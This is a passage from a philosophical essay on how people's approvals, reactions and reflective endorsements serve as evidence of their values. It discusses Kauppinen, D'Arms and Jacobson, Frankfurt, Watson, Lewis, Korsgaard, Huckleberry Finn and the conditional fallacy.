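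Kauppinen looks instead at where the attitude came from. In his example, Paul helped John move house and dragged John's new television up the stairs. Now Paul is moving and asks for help, but John stays at home to watch the television. A judge imagines being John and finds she would not want to stay at home. This is not yet moral disapproval, since she could also differ from John in her taste in wine. She then imagines being Paul and finds she would be angry. Kauppinen uses anger rather than resentment because a person can be angry without already thinking that someone has done wrong, whereas resentment may include that thought.

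The judge still has to correct for ignorance and bias, so she sets aside any false beliefs Paul has about John's motives and any peculiarities of her own, such as an unusually short temper. Kauppinen compares this to working out whether a film will frighten a child, which an adult does by imagining watching it with a child's fears. The judge has to imagine being in Paul's situation with the reactions of an informed, unbiased person. If that person would be angry too, the resulting disapproval is moral. It may still be mistaken, because Kauppinen's theory explains what it is to think something wrong and does not determine which acts are wrong.

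Many moral judgments don't arise in this way. Some are immediate gut reactions. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an arbitrary word, such as "often", and found that this affected their moral judgments about stories. In another experiment, people who had watched five minutes of comedy were more willing to accept pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five others. These experiments are limited evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua May argues that researchers have found only minor effects from emotions unrelated to the case being judged. But the objection doesn't depend on experiments. Most people have condemned somebody in a temper, and people condemn embezzlement by applying a rule, without imagining how anyone feels.

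Kauppinen answers that gut reactions and rules count as moral judgments only because the people who use them sometimes judge by impartial sympathy, or learn from others who do. He imagines Bob, who rages at anyone who beats him at bingo, calls them depraved and expects everyone to agree, but never looks at it from anyone else's position. Bob doesn't seem to be making moral judgments. A woman who makes snap judgments but reconsiders when someone challenges her is making moral judgments, although often badly.

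The answer is less convincing when applied to some other people. Children as young as three and a half think it wrong to throw sand in another child's face, even if an adult permits it. Kauppinen denies that their judgments are fully moral, partly because children may not feel guilt until about seven. But the children's reason, that it hurts, is a good moral reason. He compares autistic people's moral judgments to colour-blind people's judgments of colour, which depend on other people's eyesight. But he grants that the autistic animal scientist Temple Grandin is clearly capable of empathy, so the comparison doesn't fit her.

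The hardest case for Kauppinen is someone indifferent to suffering who works out by reasoning alone that it is wrong to break a promise. He says this person either has missed the point of morality or is drawing on sympathy without noticing. He admits that this raises a much older dispute about whether reason alone can support morality, which he doesn't try to settle.

Even if Kauppinen is right, a single moral verdict doesn't show that the judge considered anyone else's position. An observer could learn more by changing the facts of the case. If John had owed Paul nothing, a judge who had imagined being Paul would probably feel sorry for Paul but stop blaming John. A judge who condemns John either way may be applying a rule about helping people or may dislike John.

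### Deserving amusement

Not all approval is moral. When the grave judge thinks the company is right to laugh, she may mean that the joke is funny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* compares three accounts of what would make her correct. Robust realists think that whether a joke is funny, like whether a tennis ball is round, doesn't depend on how anyone responds to it. Dispositionalists think being funny is like being yellow, so a joke is funny if it amuses normal people in standard conditions. Fitting-attitude theorists think a joke is funny if it merits amusement, so even normal people in standard conditions can be amused by something that isn't funny.

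The difference matters for Smith's judge, who approves because she knows she would usually laugh. A dispositionalist can treat her tendency to laugh as fairly good evidence that the joke is funny. A fitting-attitude theorist holds that calling a joke funny means endorsing being amused by it, not predicting that one will be. Someone may know, for example, that puns always make her laugh after two glasses of wine and still think puns aren't funny.

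Fitting-attitude theories explain what is good or funny in terms of what people have reason to feel. W. D. Ross objected that explaining goodness in terms of admiration is circular, because admiring something already includes thinking it good. To avoid the same circularity, a theory of the funny has to describe amusement without mentioning the thought that something is funny. This may be possible, since laughter and enjoyment are easy to recognise in someone who has no opinion about the joke, but it is harder to do for admiration or approval.

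### The moralistic fallacy

People often argue that a joke isn't funny because it would be wrong to laugh at it. In a 2000 paper that the philosopher Vida Yao describes as now canonical, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson called this inference the moralistic fallacy. They distinguish whether an emotion is fitting, meaning that it presents its object accurately, from whether it is morally right to feel. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the example of a racist or sexist joke. There may be reasons of fit to be amused by it and moral reasons not to be.

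The distinction explains a case that Smith's theory handled badly. The woman who shares her colleague's envy of a prize-winner, but thinks they should both be ashamed of it, may be judging both whether the envy fits and whether it is wrong to feel. Envy fits when a rival has something good that one lacks, as the prize-winner does, so she can agree that it fits and still think it wrong to feel.

Moral facts affect whether some emotions fit. Indignation, for example, fits only if somebody has done wrong. Feeling indignant may be unkind, perhaps because the wrongdoer is ill, but that doesn't affect whether he did wrong.

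Cruelty may also affect whether a joke is funny. The philosopher Berys Gaut describes the moralist as holding that a joke isn't funny if it manifests ethically bad attitudes. This view has some truth to it, because a listener thinking about the victim's humiliation may find nothing left to enjoy. She might conclude that the cruelty made the joke unfunny, or only that it kept her from enjoying a funny joke. D'Arms and Jacobson's distinction doesn't settle which is correct. It only shows that she can't settle it by pointing out that amusement would be wrong.

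### Four reasons to approve of the same laugh

Suppose a dinner host tells a clever joke about an absent neighbour's stammer. All the guests laugh except one, who has worries of her own. She later says that the others were right to laugh.

She may mean that amusement fits the joke because the host's timing and wordplay were good. If so, her approval is evidence about her sense of humour, but it doesn't show that she thinks mocking people who stammer is acceptable.

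Or she may mean that the laughter was morally permissible, perhaps because she knows that the neighbour tells the same joke about himself. She could then approve of the laughter even if she thought the joke feeble, since it isn't wrong to laugh at a feeble joke. An observer would learn something about what she considers cruel, but not about what she finds funny.

She might approve because the laughter was useful. Two of the guests had quarrelled over the soup, and nobody had spoken for a minute until the joke gave them something else to think about. She could approve for this reason even if she thought the joke feeble and unkind, so approval for this reason mainly shows that she cares about peace at the table.

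Finally, she may think that laughing was polite, because silence would have embarrassed the host. Her approval would then be evidence that she values good manners or the host's feelings. It would not even show that she thinks anyone was amused, since people can laugh politely at a joke that bores them.

Gaut separates laughter from amusement for a similar reason. If Joe often does funny things by accident and is easily hurt, it may be entirely proper to find him amusing but wrong to laugh at him. Politeness and usefulness mostly concern laughter, which people can partly control, whereas fit concerns amusement. The guest's remark that the others were right to laugh could be about either the laughter or the amusement.

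A judge's verdict is much weaker evidence if the observer doesn't know which question the judge was answering. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a guest shares the host's sense of humour, and starts with a probability of 0.5. If all guests judged whether the host's reaction was fitting, and approved with probability 0.9 if they shared the host's sense of humour and 0.2 if they didn't, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5. An approval would then raise the observer's probability to 0.82. Now suppose that half the guests who share it and half of those who don't judge whether the reaction is polite instead, and approve with probability 0.8 in either case. The ratio falls to 0.85/0.5 = 1.7, and an approval raises the probability only to 0.63.

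The judge may disapprove of the laughter because she is thinking about the neighbour, even though she found the joke as funny as everyone else did. An observer who concludes from her disapproval that she has a different sense of humour is also committing a version of the moralistic fallacy.

### Reasons of the wrong kind

A host who pays his guests to be amused by his joke gives them a reason to be amused, but he doesn't make the joke any funnier. Philosophers call the payment a reason of the wrong kind. The joke's clever ending is a reason of the right kind, because it bears on whether the joke is funny. Fitting-attitude theories depend on this distinction. They define a funny joke as one that people have reason to be amused by, so if payment counted as a reason, a host could make any joke funny by paying people to be amused.

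The problem extends beyond bribes and amusement to desire and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that wanting happiness might make people less likely to get it. That would be a good reason not to want happiness, but it wouldn't show that happiness is undesirable. Heuer's *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* begins with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because a believer may gain everything and can lose nothing. Even if Pascal was right about what a believer could gain, he gave no evidence that God exists.

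Heuer credits "The Strike of the Demon", a 2004 paper by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, with shaping the current debate. In the standard case, a demon threatens to hurt people unless they admire him. The threat gives them a powerful reason to admire him. Everyone agrees that he still isn't admirable, but nobody has found a generally accepted rule that explains why.

The demon's threat is a problem for the simple proposal that reasons of the right kind are facts about the object, while reasons of the wrong kind are facts about the benefits of having the attitude. The threat is also a fact about the demon, who hurts people for not admiring him. A stricter version would count only the features for which people admire someone. A frightened person admires the demon to escape pain, and may not admire him for making the threat. But the demon can demand that people admire him for his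 determination to punish them. They then have to admire him for the threat itself, which still doesn't make him admirable.

Other philosophers deny that the threat is a reason to admire the demon. They think it is a reason to want to admire him, or to do something that would make you admire him, such as visiting a hypnotist. This explains why offers of money rarely produce sincere amusement. But failing to move us directly isn't enough to make a reason the wrong kind, because reasons of the right kind can fail in the same way. The grave judge sees exactly what is funny about the joke and still doesn't laugh. Opponents also think it obvious that a payment for admiring someone counts in favour of admiring him, however hard it is to earn.

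A rule for when a reaction is correct has to distinguish the ways in which a fact can support that reaction. It can't just sort facts into those that make the reaction correct and those that make it beneficial, because the same fact can do both. Suppose a host promises a prize to every guest who is amused by a clever joke. The cleverness of his next joke is a reason to be amused because it makes the joke funny, and also because the amused guests will win a prize.

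D'Arms and Jacobson's idea of accuracy picks out the right kind of reason fairly well. Fear presents something as dangerous, so a reason for fear is of the right kind if it bears on whether the thing is dangerous. Similarly, a joke's cleverness supports amusement because it bears on whether the joke is funny, which the prize does not. But this seems to explain fitting amusement by whether the joke is funny, and fitting-attitude theories explain what is funny by fitting amusement. Some philosophers accept this circle and think it is still informative, as one might explain red and the experience of red in terms of each other. Others hope to escape it by describing each emotion well enough.

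When a judge approves of a group's laughter at a joke, an observer can make some progress in learning her values without a general solution. He can find out whether she would still approve if nobody heard her verdict and she gained nothing by giving it. If not, she was responding to the audience or the reward, and her approval is weak evidence of what she thinks of the joke. Even if she would, he still has to find out whether she thought the laughter was fitting, permissible, useful or polite.

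## Are a person's values what she would endorse on reflection?

A woman who envies a prize-winner and is ashamed of it is judging her own reaction to a situation she is in, rather than one she has to imagine. Her envy suggests that she cares about being admired, while her shame suggests that she cares about being glad for other people. On a reflective-endorsement account, if she still supports the shame after examining it, she values generosity and merely suffers from envy.

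### The unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known version of this idea in a 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Watson reprinted it alongside his own criticism in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt called desires to do or have things first-order desires. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. For example, someone may want to want to exercise, or want to stop wanting revenge.

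Frankfurt used "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. In his example, a doctor who treats addicts thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor has a second-order desire, because he wants to crave the drug, but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take it. He may arrange things so that he can't.

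Frankfurt then compared addicts with the same physical dependence. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always loses his struggle against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt thought that by forming this volition he identifies with the desire to refrain, so he can reasonably claim that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins. He may be clever at getting the drug, but he never asks whether he wants his craving to move him. A third, the willing addict, is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

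All of these men take the drug whenever the craving comes, so their purchases are no evidence of which man is which. Asking each man what he thinks of his craving would separate the willing addict from the unwilling one. The willing addict's approval need not be moral. Frankfurt noted that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

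### Is a desire about a desire any more one's own?

Gary Watson asked why this kind of preference should have any special authority. The addict's wish to be free of his craving is itself a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict. He might not care whether that wish prevails, in which case he would be a wanton about his second-order desires. A third-order desire wouldn't help, because the same question arises about it.

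Frankfurt anticipated the regress and thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with one of her desires, because such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work has already decided that there is nothing further to ask. Watson called this reply either lame or an admission that these orders are not fundamental. If commitment means only that she refuses to go any higher, the refusal is arbitrary. If it means more, commitment is what makes a desire her own, and people can commit to a course of action without thinking about their desires.

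Frankfurt put more weight on commitment in his later articles. As T. M. Scanlon describes them, having the will one wants depends on identifying wholeheartedly with some of one's higher-order attitudes rather than others. Frankfurt compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column twice and is confident of the total can stop, even though she could keep checking forever. In the 1990s he described wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's desires, which means having no inclination to change them after considering them. This stops the regress, because lacking an inclination is not a further desire. The comparison with arithmetic is less helpful, because a sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone is confident of it. People can also be satisfied with their desires because somebody has conditioned them. Watson mentions the citizens of *Brave New World*, who might have exactly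 the wills they want because their rulers have shaped what they want.

On Watson's own account, valuing and desiring have different sources. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees anything good in doing so, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh. Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, but he counts the lack of sex as a loss. The other believes that his sexual desires are the devil's work and thinks he loses nothing. Although both men act the same way, only the first sees any value in sex.

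Watson held that a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. Her second-order volitions, or wants about which desires she acts on, follow from these values. For example, if she judges that she ought to finish her work, she wants to act on her desire to finish it. Watson admitted that the idea that most people have such articulate views is something of a fiction.

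Watson also saw that guilt does not always express a value. Someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong may still feel averse to it when he can see no reason to stay married. Similarly, if the unwilling addict hates his addiction only because his parents taught him to, and he can't find anything wrong with it himself, his self-disapproval is evidence about his upbringing and not about his values.

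*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) is a set of three papers on what makes something a value. Michael Smith gives an example in his paper that bears on Watson's objection. He dislikes people who grin constantly, but he would consider getting rid of the dislike if someone gave him a way to do it and a reason. He would not give up his concern for justice so easily. One explanation is that he dislikes the version of himself who doesn't care about justice. Smith finds this unsatisfying, because that other self would dislike the actual Smith for caring about more than himself. He concludes that disapproval, unlike dislike, implies that the other person has made a mistake.

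His argument supports Watson, because two people who merely dislike each other's desires need something other than another desire to settle which of them is right. But an observer who only wants to know what someone values can make progress without settling who is right. If a man would refuse a free and harmless pill that stopped him caring about justice, but would take one that stopped him minding grins, that is good evidence that his concern for justice is among his values and his dislike of grins is not.

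### Why Lewis's definition depends on imagination

David Lewis kept the idea of a desire about a desire, but he distinguished what a person values from what is really a value. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1989), he defined a value as something we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value. The definition needs an account of what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

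Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict wants his high but does not want to want it, so he doesn't value it. He does value an ordinary, sober state of mind, because he wants to want it, even if the prospect doesn't attract him at all. Frankfurt's example of a doctor is a problem for this definition, because the doctor wants to want a drug, yet it would be odd to say that he values it. But he wants the craving only because it would help his patients, which looks like the wrong kind of reason. The definition works better if it covers only cases in which someone wants a desire because of what it is a desire for.

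Lewis's ideal condition is the fullest imaginative acquaintance that is humanly possible, and he thought that what a person valued under it would be an infallible guide to what is a value. Someone may like the idea of a life without loyalties, or of a world in which nobody ever disagrees, with little notion of what either would be like. Her enthusiasm then has little bearing on whether either is a value. It would count for more if she pictured a year in which nobody relied on her, including the evenings and the illnesses, and still wanted to want such a life.

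Imagination matters so much in this definition because nothing else in it can correct a mistake. Lewis wanted to reduce facts about value to facts about psychology, so he could not require his ideal judge to be wise or good without first explaining wisdom or goodness. Requiring her to have more information would not have been enough. A student may know the pay, hours and divorce rate of surgeons without knowing what it would be like to be one, and he needs to know this before he can tell whether he wants to want that life.

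In a related claim about perception, Mark Johnston argues that a person who has never been moved by the particular ways things are beautiful, charming or horrific is ignorant of those values. If so, a judge who has learned from others which poems are beautiful, but has never been moved by one, does not fully know what she is approving of.

Adam Smith's busy passer-by also relied on an imagined reaction, but she only had to predict what she would feel. To apply Lewis's definition, she would have to predict what she would want to want, which is harder because people can vividly imagine a feeling and still be unsure whether they would like to have it. Nobody has the fullest possible acquaintance with anything, so an ordinary verdict is evidence of a value only to the extent that better acquaintance would leave it unchanged. Every definition of value by hypothetical reactions also raises the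 question of whether the better-acquainted person would still be a good guide for the actual one.

Lewis took "we" to mean the speaker and people relevantly like him. If two groups would want to want different things even after the fullest acquaintance, each group has its own values and neither is mistaken. An observer can therefore learn one person's values from another's only if he knows the two people are alike in this respect.

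Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, similarly describes how people find out what has basic value. They get clear about what something is like, then see whether their response gives them at least a vicarious experience of valuing it for its own sake. She points out that this is puzzling, because people also use value judgments to criticise such responses. For example, someone may care a great deal about keeping her home spotless but doubt that a spotless home has much value.

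On Lewis's theory, this doubt can only be about how she would respond if she imagined spotless and untidy homes properly. Svavarsdóttir thinks ordinary doubts about value go further. Lewis had challenged his critics to tell a detailed story in which something is a value although we are not disposed to value it. Svavarsdóttir answers that theology can supply one, presumably because a believer can suppose that God's purposes make something valuable however people respond to it. Her answer is persuasive as a point about the ordinary concept of value, since such a believer does not seem to contradict himself. She suggests that Lewis's followers could instead defend his definition as a proposal for changing that concept.

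They could also say that a person who questions her commitments often wants to go through the thoughts and feelings herself, rather than learn a fact about her dispositions. Suppose an oracle told the woman with the spotless home that she would stop caring about it after full reflection. Svavarsdóttir compares this to learning the killer's name on the first page of a thriller. If this is right, even an accurate prediction of what someone would endorse is not a substitute for her endorsement.

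### Does the moral sense approve of itself?

Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) treats endorsement as a verdict on whether a desire is a reason to act. Unlike an angry dog, an angry person can notice that she wants to shout, step back from the desire, and ask whether it gives her a reason to shout. If she can endorse acting on the desire after reflecting on it, she has a reason, and otherwise she doesn't. For Korsgaard, a reason is what a person has when reflection succeeds, not something that was already there for reflection to detect.

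Korsgaard finds an early version of this test in Hume's remark that we must approve of our sense of virtue. Sayre-McCord took the remark as a requirement on standards, but Korsgaard reads it as Hume's answer to anyone who asks why moral feelings should have authority. Through the moral sense, we approve of traits that are useful or agreeable to their owners or to other people. Having a moral sense is itself such a trait, so a person who judges her moral sense by its own standards will approve of it. Hume thought that virtue is also in a person's own interest, so someone who judges morality by self-interest has no complaint against it either.

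Korsgaard contrasts the moral sense, which passes the test of being applied to itself, with reason, which fails it when a person applies reason to itself without restraint. Hume had argued earlier in the *Treatise* that anyone who makes a judgment should allow for the chance that she is mistaken, then for the chance of a mistake in that allowance, and so on until no confidence remains.

But Korsgaard thinks that Hume applied the test too broadly. In her example, a lawyer draws up a will leaving a client's fortune to medical research. After he dies, she finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and nobody would know if she suppressed it. She approves of honesty as a trait because it is usually useful, and she would disapprove of herself for cheating. But she can see that honesty will do no good here, and she may wonder why its usual usefulness should decide what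 she does now. Korsgaard concludes that a person has to test each motive as she is about to act on it. This leads Korsgaard to Kant's test of whether one could will one's principle as a law. In the example, an observer who knows that the lawyer endorses honesty in general still doesn't know whether she endorses producing this will.

People with terrible values can pass a test of reflective endorsement. G. A. Cohen, in a reply included in Korsgaard's book, imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When his feelings tempt him to back out of doing something hideous, he steels himself to do it. Korsgaard conceded that his obligations are in a sense real, but she thought that if he reflected further he would find that he had to value humanity in everyone and give up his role. That last step is much disputed. Even if she is right about what he ought to conclude, he values strength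 and honour now, and his endorsement of the code is good evidence that he does.

### Approving of courage and condemning cruelty

Suppose a woman sees a firefighter run into a burning house and thinks he was right to do it. When she imagines being in his place, she wants only to run away. If approving of someone's reaction requires having a similar one, it isn't obvious how she can approve of his. Adam Smith's explanation of why people admire composure under pain also applies to danger. A spectator's imagined fear is always weaker than real fear, so the firefighter's calm is close to what she feels for him. She admires him because she knows how rarely people stay calm in real danger. She may also be sharing the gratitude of the family he rescues. Neither explanation makes her approval evidence that she would be brave herself.

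On Lewis's account, she values being courageous if she would like to want to go in. Her fear isn't evidence against this, just as the addict's craving isn't evidence that he values the drug. But she may be glad that firefighters are brave without wishing to be braver herself. In that case she values living among brave people. An observer who heard only her approval couldn't tell whether she valued that or being courageous herself.

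Charles Taylor, in an essay that Watson also reprinted, adds a distinction between reasons for rejecting a desire. An ambitious officer may want to overcome an impulse to flee because he would lose a promotion if he fled. He has no objection to cowardice that does him no harm. Another officer rejects the impulse because giving in to it would be base. For her, fleeing conflicts with courage whatever the circumstances, since resisting such impulses is part of being courageous. Both officers have the same second-order volition, but only she values courage for its own sake. An observer could detect this difference by asking whether they would still object to fleeing if it would help their careers.

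A man might enjoy watching a bully humiliate someone while condemning both the bully and his own enjoyment. His reaction matches the bully's, so on the simplest version of the matching account he approves. Adam Smith's answer to the envy case was that a person must also picture the other side. That answer fails here if the man has thoroughly imagined being the victim and still enjoys what he sees. On endorsement accounts, which handle the case more easily, his enjoyment is like the squash player's urge, and he does not value cruelty.

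A man who condemns humiliating videos but watches them every evening may be like the unwilling addict, or he may only have learned what to say. Watson accepted that if a supposed evaluation never inclined someone to act, that would be evidence that the person didn't really hold it. The man's other reactions also help to show which is true. If he is dismayed when he catches himself laughing, or pays for software that blocks the videos, he probably means what he says.

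Either an endorsement or a reaction can be the better evidence of a value, depending on how common each is among people who lack the value. The figures in these examples are invented. Almost everyone fears fire. Suppose 90 per cent of people who value being courageous would be terrified in a fire, and 95 per cent of everyone else would. The likelihood ratio for terror is then about 0.95, so it is hardly evidence at all. If 70 per cent of those who value being courageous say they want to be braver, against 35 per cent of everyone else, saying so has a ratio of 2. For cruelty, the reaction may be the better evidence, because people find it easy to condemn what everyone around them condemns. If 98 per cent of people who care about victims condemn bullying when asked, and 90 per cent of people who don't care also condemn it, condemnation has a ratio of only 1.09. If 10 per cent of those who care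 laugh at a real humiliation, against 40 per cent of those who don't, not laughing has a ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck's reactions are better than the principles he endorses. Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is a kind of theft. Jim tells him that he plans to reach a free state, save money to buy his wife's freedom, and then buy their children or get someone to steal them. Huck is appalled, because the children belong to a man who has never harmed him. He feels that he has wronged Jim's owner and sets off in the canoe to report Jim. As he leaves, Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had. Two armed men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell the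 truth, but can't, and says the man is white.

Huck blames himself for being weak rather than concluding that his principles were wrong. Then he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides not to bother about right and wrong in future.

Jonathan Bennett, in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), described the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy fortunately won. He contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who he thought also had a bad morality and some human sympathies, but overrode the sympathies. If a person's values are simply whatever he endorses, then Huck valued the property rights of slave owners and protecting Jim was a lapse like the addict's, which is hard to believe.

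Bennett thought people need principles for times when their sympathy is weak or misdirected. A mother whose sick child clings to her in terror may strongly want to keep him away from the doctor, and she would be wrong to do so. But Bennett thought people should also check their principles against their sympathies and be willing to revise them, which Huck never does.

Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives Huck more credit. She argues that he can't hand Jim over because he has come to see Jim as a person, although he wouldn't put it that way. He has spent days talking with Jim and has found that Jim's hopes and fears are much like his own, so his motive is more than a pang of feeling. If he had lied only because he was squeamish about chains, he would deserve less admiration. On Arpaly's view, Huck responds to a good reason without believing that it is one, and he is mistaken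 about his own motives.

Evidence provides a good argument for Arpaly's view. Nearly every white child in Huck's town learned that slaves were property. A kind boy and a callous boy would both have endorsed the rule, so endorsing it barely helps tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is near 1). A callous boy would have been much less likely than a kind one to lie to armed men to protect Jim, as Huck did. Huck's guilt also resembles the aversion to divorce that Watson traced to upbringing. But Watson's account does not clearly support Arpaly's conclusion, because if asked for his principles in a cool moment, Huck would probably state the ones he had learned.

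A defender of endorsement can reply that Huck has not really reflected. He adopted a rule from the people around him and gave up thinking about it when it conflicted with what he did. Lewis would ask what Huck would want to want if he fully imagined Jim's life, including living apart from his children with no right to see them. Huck would then plausibly want to keep the feelings that stopped him from reporting Jim. The theory gives the right answer in this case, but it relies on an endorsement Huck never gives. We should also be wary of reaching that answer so easily, since we know how we want Huck's reflection to turn out, and the Mafioso might reflect for years and still keep his code.

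What a person endorses on reflection is sometimes a better guide to his values than his reactions are. A man believes firmly in racial equality but feels uneasy when a black family moves in next door. He is ashamed of the unease, tries to overcome it, and would take a pill to be rid of it. Few people would conclude that the unease reveals what he values.

Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder (2009) tested this difference by giving people one of two stories about a man, George. In one, George believes in advancing his own race at the expense of others, but often feels guilty when he harms people of other races and wishes he didn't. In the other, he believes in racial equality but feels drawn to discrimination and wishes he didn't. People were more willing to agree that the first George really valued equality than that the second really valued discrimination. The conflict has the same structure in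 both stories, so readers seem to have relied partly on their own view of what is good. They may instead have charitably assumed that George had other decent attitudes that the story didn't mention. Either way, people who infer from Huck's lie that Huck values Jim's freedom should check whether they would draw the same kind of inference from a feeling they deplored.

Huck and the uneasy neighbour may also differ in a way that doesn't depend on which values are good. The more Huck learns about Jim, the harder he finds it to act on his rule. Suppose that as the neighbour gets to know the family, his unease fades but his belief in equality doesn't. Closer acquaintance then makes Huck's principle harder to act on, whereas it weakens the neighbour's feeling. An observer would get better evidence from watching this happen than from a single verdict or reaction, but he would have to follow them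 for some time. If he had only asked Huck on the riverbank whether a boy ought to report a runaway slave, Huck would sincerely have said yes.

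## What goes wrong when values are defined by hypothetical reactions?

Lewis can credit Huck with valuing Jim's freedom only by appealing to an endorsement that Huck never gave. Many other philosophers have explained value by reactions that a person does not have but would have in better conditions. Their theories share a form:

X is valuable for S if and only if S would react to X in way R under conditions C

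Here S is a person, and X is anything she might want, do or care about. In Lewis's definition, R is wanting to want X, and C is the fullest imaginative acquaintance with X. Other philosophers have used the same form, with different reactions and conditions, to define what is good for a person or what she has reason to do. Idealisation means replacing her actual reactions with the ones she would have under C.

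The words "if and only if" make this a strong claim, because a single case of the reaction without the value, or the value without the reaction, refutes it. A weaker claim is that the reaction is evidence of the value, which requires only a likelihood ratio above 1. A barometer's readings can sometimes be wrong and still be good evidence of rain, so an objection may refute the definition without refuting the weaker claim.

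Choosing conditions under which the definition could never fail doesn't fix the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Reasons for Action* gives the example that anyone with a reason to do something would be motivated to do it if she were motivated to do everything she had reason to do. That is true, but we can't learn from it which reasons she has.

### The defeated squash player

Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, described a mistake he found in the work of many philosophers, including in John Rawls's definition of "good". The mistake is to explain how things are by how they would be under some condition, without allowing for what the condition itself would change. Similarly, a cold thermometer put in a thimble of hot water gives too low a reading because it cools the water.

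A map would be very valuable to a woman lost in a strange city. But if its value to her is defined by how she would react with full information, the definition wrongly implies that the map has no value to her, because she would then already know the streets. Tubert (2016) makes the general point in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that people often have reason to look for information or to become more rational, but a fully informed and rational person would want to do neither.

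Michael Smith's *Internal Reasons* (1995) showed that the mistake can be dangerous. It reworks Watson's example of a squash player who has lost and wants to smash her opponent in the face with the racquet. If she were fully rational, she would be calm and would want to walk over and shake his hand. On the example model, she should do what her calm self would do. But she is still furious, and if she gets that close to him she will hit him.

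Smith's repair, which Tubert also credits to Peter Railton, is to ask the calm self for advice instead of copying her. On this advice model, what matters is what the calm self would want the angry one to do, given how angry she is. Smith's answer is that she should smile politely and leave as soon as she can. The definition becomes:

X is valuable for S if and only if S, under conditions C, would want her actual self to have X

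This also solves the map problem, since an informed woman would want her lost self to have a map. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's article, explains the change as asking my better self what he would do if he were me, instead of asking what I would do if I were him. Adam Smith's judge faced a similar choice between imagining being the other person and imagining herself in his place. An expert rating a beginner's tax guide follows the example model if she marks it down because it teaches her nothing. To follow the advice model, she has to ask what she would give a beginner to read.

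García Duque (2019), in *The concept of 'rationality' in the practical sphere*, doubts that the two models differ. He points out that people teach sportsmanship and self-control, that many losing players do shake hands, and that the calm self could advise a handshake. He is right about players who can control themselves, because both models give the same result for them. But the models can give different results when the actual player might lose control and hit her opponent. If a blow would be fifty times as bad as a handshake would be good, the calm self should advise a handshake only if the chance of a blow is below about 2 per cent.

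### What the repair costs

The adviser has to decide which of the actual person's desires to take into account. Tubert gives the example of Irina, whose craving for pickles gives her a reason to eat some. In a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains gin but actually contains petrol. An adviser should take Irina's craving into account but disregard the man's wish to drink from that glass.

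Tubert proposes that the adviser hold fixed any desire that doesn't depend on another desire, and examine the reasoning behind the rest. The adviser would then keep Irina's craving but drop the man's wish to drink from the glass, because that wish depends on a desire for gin and a false belief about the glass. This handles both cases well, but the squash player's urge to hit her opponent doesn't seem to depend on another desire either. Tubert could answer that the adviser weighs the urge against the player's other basic desires, such as a desire not to injure people. But if the player had no such desires, the adviser might recommend hitting the opponent.

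The repair also weakens the connection between value and the person's own motives, which was much of the appeal of explaining value by her reactions. Tubert quotes the philosopher Robert Johnson's objection that, on the advice model, there may be nobody who wants to do what the adviser recommends. The calm player has no need to leave the court, and the angry one may not want to. David Sobel objected that the player's reason for leaving, that she might hit someone, may then explain nothing that either version of her does. Tubert replies that the adviser must consider what the actual player can recognise and respond to, so there must be some possible situation in which she leaves for that reason. This restores only a weak connection, because a person may be able to respond to a reason that never moves her.

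Advice from an ideal self is also hard to get. Wiland (2000), in *Good Advice and Rational Action*, points out that people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise, and that they take advice only from other people. The player has to guess, while she is angry, what her calm self would tell her.

The conditional fallacy does less harm when hypothetical reactions are used as evidence of what people value than when they define it, because an observer can often tell where the fallacy will occur. It occurs when the ideal conditions remove whatever made something valuable. For example, a lost woman needs a map, but an informed version of her would know the streets and be indifferent to it. She would be indifferent whether or not the actual woman needed a map, so her indifference isn't evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). But her preferences among destinations are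 good evidence of where the lost woman wants to go.

Similarly, the calm player's wish to shake hands is poor evidence of what she should do while angry, but good evidence that she values sportsmanship. A player who cared only about winning would be much less likely to want to shake hands once calm.

### Can anyone know what every option is like?

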